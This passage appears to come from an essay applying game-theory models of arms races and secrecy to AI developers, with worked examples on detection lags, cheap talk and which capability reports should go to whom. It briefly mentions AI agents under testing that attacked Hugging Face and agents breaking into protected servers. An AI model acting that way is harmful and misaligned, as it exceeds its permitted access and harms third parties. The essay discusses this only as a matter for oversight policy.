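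If the risk is low enough, each would rather race whatever the other does. If it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium even when cheating stays hidden for a long time. In between, restraint depends on the threat that if one developer cheats, the other will start racing too. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new system stays hidden until its developer deploys it. A developer that cheats can build up a lead during this lag, and since its rival can't go faster than full speed, it keeps the lead. At intermediate risk, restraint is an equilibrium only if

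lag ≤ the lag at which cheating becomes as profitable as restraint

An invented example shows how to find that limit. Suppose developing at full speed makes a company's profits grow by 60% a year and its rival's shrink by 40%. Safety research can keep up with development at half that speed. The companies discount future profits by 30% a year, and the risk of disaster is 12% a year whenever either company gets ahead of safety research. These percentages are all continuous rates, so they can be added.

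Under restraint, a company's own growth is 30%, its rival costs it 20% and discounting takes another 30%. The value of its future profits therefore shrinks by 20% a year, and the whole stream is worth 1 ÷ 0.20, or 5 years of current profit. A cheat grows by 60% but adds the 12% risk of disaster. Its stream shrinks by only 2% a year while the rival is still holding back, and by 22% once the rival races as well. For a lag of L years:

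value of cheating = (1 − e^(−0.02L)) ÷ 0.02 + e^(−0.02L) ÷ 0.22

With instant detection this is 4.5, so cheating doesn't pay. After a lag of 26 weeks it reaches 5.0, and with a lag of a year it is 5.4. The longest lag that restraint can survive depends heavily on the risk:

| Risk of disaster per year when ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which restraint is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
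| 11% | 13 weeks |
| 12% | 26 weeks |
| 15% | 67 weeks |
| 20% | 150 weeks |
| 30% or more | Any |

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks. In this example, a six-week lag would prevent restraint only if the risk were between 10% and about 10.5%. A one-year lag would prevent it at any risk from 10% to nearly 14%.

In the model, a hidden system brings in no profit and poses no danger until its developer deploys it. Neither assumption fits AI well. Companies use unreleased models in their own research, which makes cheating more attractive, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. Even with almost instant disclosure, both developers may race because each expects the other to, unless the risk is high enough to make racing unprofitable.

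Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the lag. But METR's access to Anthropic's internal models shortens it only if OpenAI and other rivals learn of a breach quickly. If METR tells only Anthropic or publishes months later, rivals can't respond in time.

Faster detection isn't always better either, and a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which developers can't restart once they have stopped, and news that one has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. But each developer may also suspect that its rival would never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster news can then increase the danger, because it shortens the wait for proof that the rival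 has stopped and so makes each developer more willing to wait. If both wait, neither stops. Only much faster news makes stopping early worthwhile again.

### Why the two approaches disagree

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger, while *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that secrecy does. The results differ partly because the rivals choose once in the first model and repeatedly in the second. In the first, two equally capable states that know each other's capabilities still cut back on safety, because neither can punish the other afterwards. In the second, two equally capable developers can hold back, because each expects the other to respond to cheating by racing.

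A state in the first model learns the size of the gap, which it can't change, and can then work out how safely it can proceed. A developer in the second model already knows where its rival started and needs to learn only whether the rival has sped up since.

If an institute publishes a laboratory's exact scores every month, rivals can see whether the laboratory has broken an agreement and how close they are to catching up. If it publishes only whether the laboratory is within the agreed limit, rivals can still see a violation but don't learn much about how close they are. This would preserve the threat that sustains restraint while giving close rivals less reason to cut back on safety.

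### Fear, reassurance and deliberate ambiguity

Two states may also race because each fears that the other will. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a small chance that the other side is aggressive can cause an arms race between two states that both want to avoid one.

Suppose it costs a state 10 to be unarmed when its rival is armed. Arming costs something between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely, and each state knows only its own cost. Being the only armed state brings a gain of 0.4. The 5% of states whose costs are below 0.4 will arm whatever happens, while the rest would prefer that nobody did. But if there is a 5% chance that the rival will arm, arming is worthwhile for any state with a cost below

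0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.88

That is 11% of states. Their rivals can work this out, so each must allow for an 11% chance that the other side arms. This raises the share that arms to 18%, then 27%, 37% and so on until every state arms. Accurate information would help, because this spiral need not start if even one state's cost is public knowledge.

Cheap talk can also help. Baliga and Sjöström describe an equilibrium in which each state first calls itself a "hawk" or a "dove". Peaceful states say "dove", and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to arm against an unarmed rival. States in between say "hawk", because they mainly want to know what the other will do. If both say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", only the aggressive states arm.

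In the example, the chance that both states arm falls from 100% to 32%. Neither arms in 44% of cases, and only one does in 24%. If only 0.5% of states were certain to arm, the chance that both did would be 9%. A promise to slow down if the other side does may therefore be worth making even if nobody can check it. But the other side can't tell whether the promise is sincere. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep.

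The result also requires that a state gain little by arming when its rival does not. If winning an AI race gave a state decisive power over its rivals, nearly every state might want to race even against a rival that held back, and talk would achieve nothing.

A weak state may prefer to keep others uncertain about its capability. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) studies a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Uncertainty about its weapons partly substitutes for having them, so the country has less reason to build any. This reduces the risk of proliferation, but ambiguity doesn't always protect the country from attack.

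During the missile gap, Khrushchev's bluff may have let the Soviet Union get by with 4 missiles for a while, but it also gave the Americans a reason to build more. Similarly, a state that hints at a secret AI breakthrough might feel less pressure to achieve one, while its rivals feel more. Revealing its weakness would calm its rivals but could push the state itself to race. It is unclear whether openness or ambiguity is safer without knowing which side would react more strongly.

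### Who should see which report, and when?

These models suggest that different kinds of information should go to different readers. The table assumes that rivals have agreed on some limit and that a neutral assessment body can check it.

| Information | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each side is within the limit | Every party to the agreement | On a fixed schedule, and immediately after a breach |
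| Exact capability scores | The assessment body, and regulators for their own country's companies | Before internal use begins |
| Ways to make systems safer | Everyone, including rivals | As soon as someone has checked that they don't also add dangerous capabilities |
| How dangerous a kind of system is | Every government and developer | As soon as the evidence is sound |

The case for sharing safety methods comes from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. In the earlier example, safety research could keep up with AI development at half of full speed, and restraint was possible only if the risk was at least 10% a year. If safety research could keep up with development at three quarters of full speed, a risk of 5% a year would be enough.

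Keeping exact scores from rivals makes sense only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, publishing them tends to reduce the danger. Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as researchers become surer of what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, but by 1942 they had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. Leaders' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as the truth, so exaggerated claims that a breakthrough is near could cause the same corner-cutting as a real breakthrough.

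If an assessment body published capability gaps only when they were large enough to reassure everyone, rivals would soon learn that no announcement meant a smaller gap. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and the body announces only gaps above 0.9, which about 14% of pairs have. When it announces nothing, the expected gap falls from 0.48 to 0.38, and rivals that now think they are close have more reason to cut safety. The body would do better to decide in advance which scores it will never publish, and to withhold them whatever they turn out to be. A sudden switch from openness to secrecy would be just as revealing, since rivals could take it as a sign that the race had become close. Secrecy also works only against rivals that can't get the scores from spies or by testing a released model.

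Accurate findings that AI is less dangerous than developers believed can also undermine restraint. In the example, developers that believed the risk was 15% a year could hold back as long as they discovered cheating within 67 weeks. If a better study put the risk at 8%, they would both race, and the chance of disaster over the next five years would rise from zero to 33%. They would accept this because they count only their own profits, while everyone else would bear most of the harm. If the assessment body hid the study, it would lose its credibility as soon as someone else repeated the work. Governments that want developers to keep holding back after such a finding would need to impose a binding limit.

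Incident alerts are hard to fit into these categories, because a warning that an agent has broken into protected servers also reveals what the agent's developer can build. The sender could describe how to recognise and stop the agent without naming the model or giving its test scores. A rival would probably still learn something about the gap between them, but without the alert it couldn't defend its own servers against the same attack.
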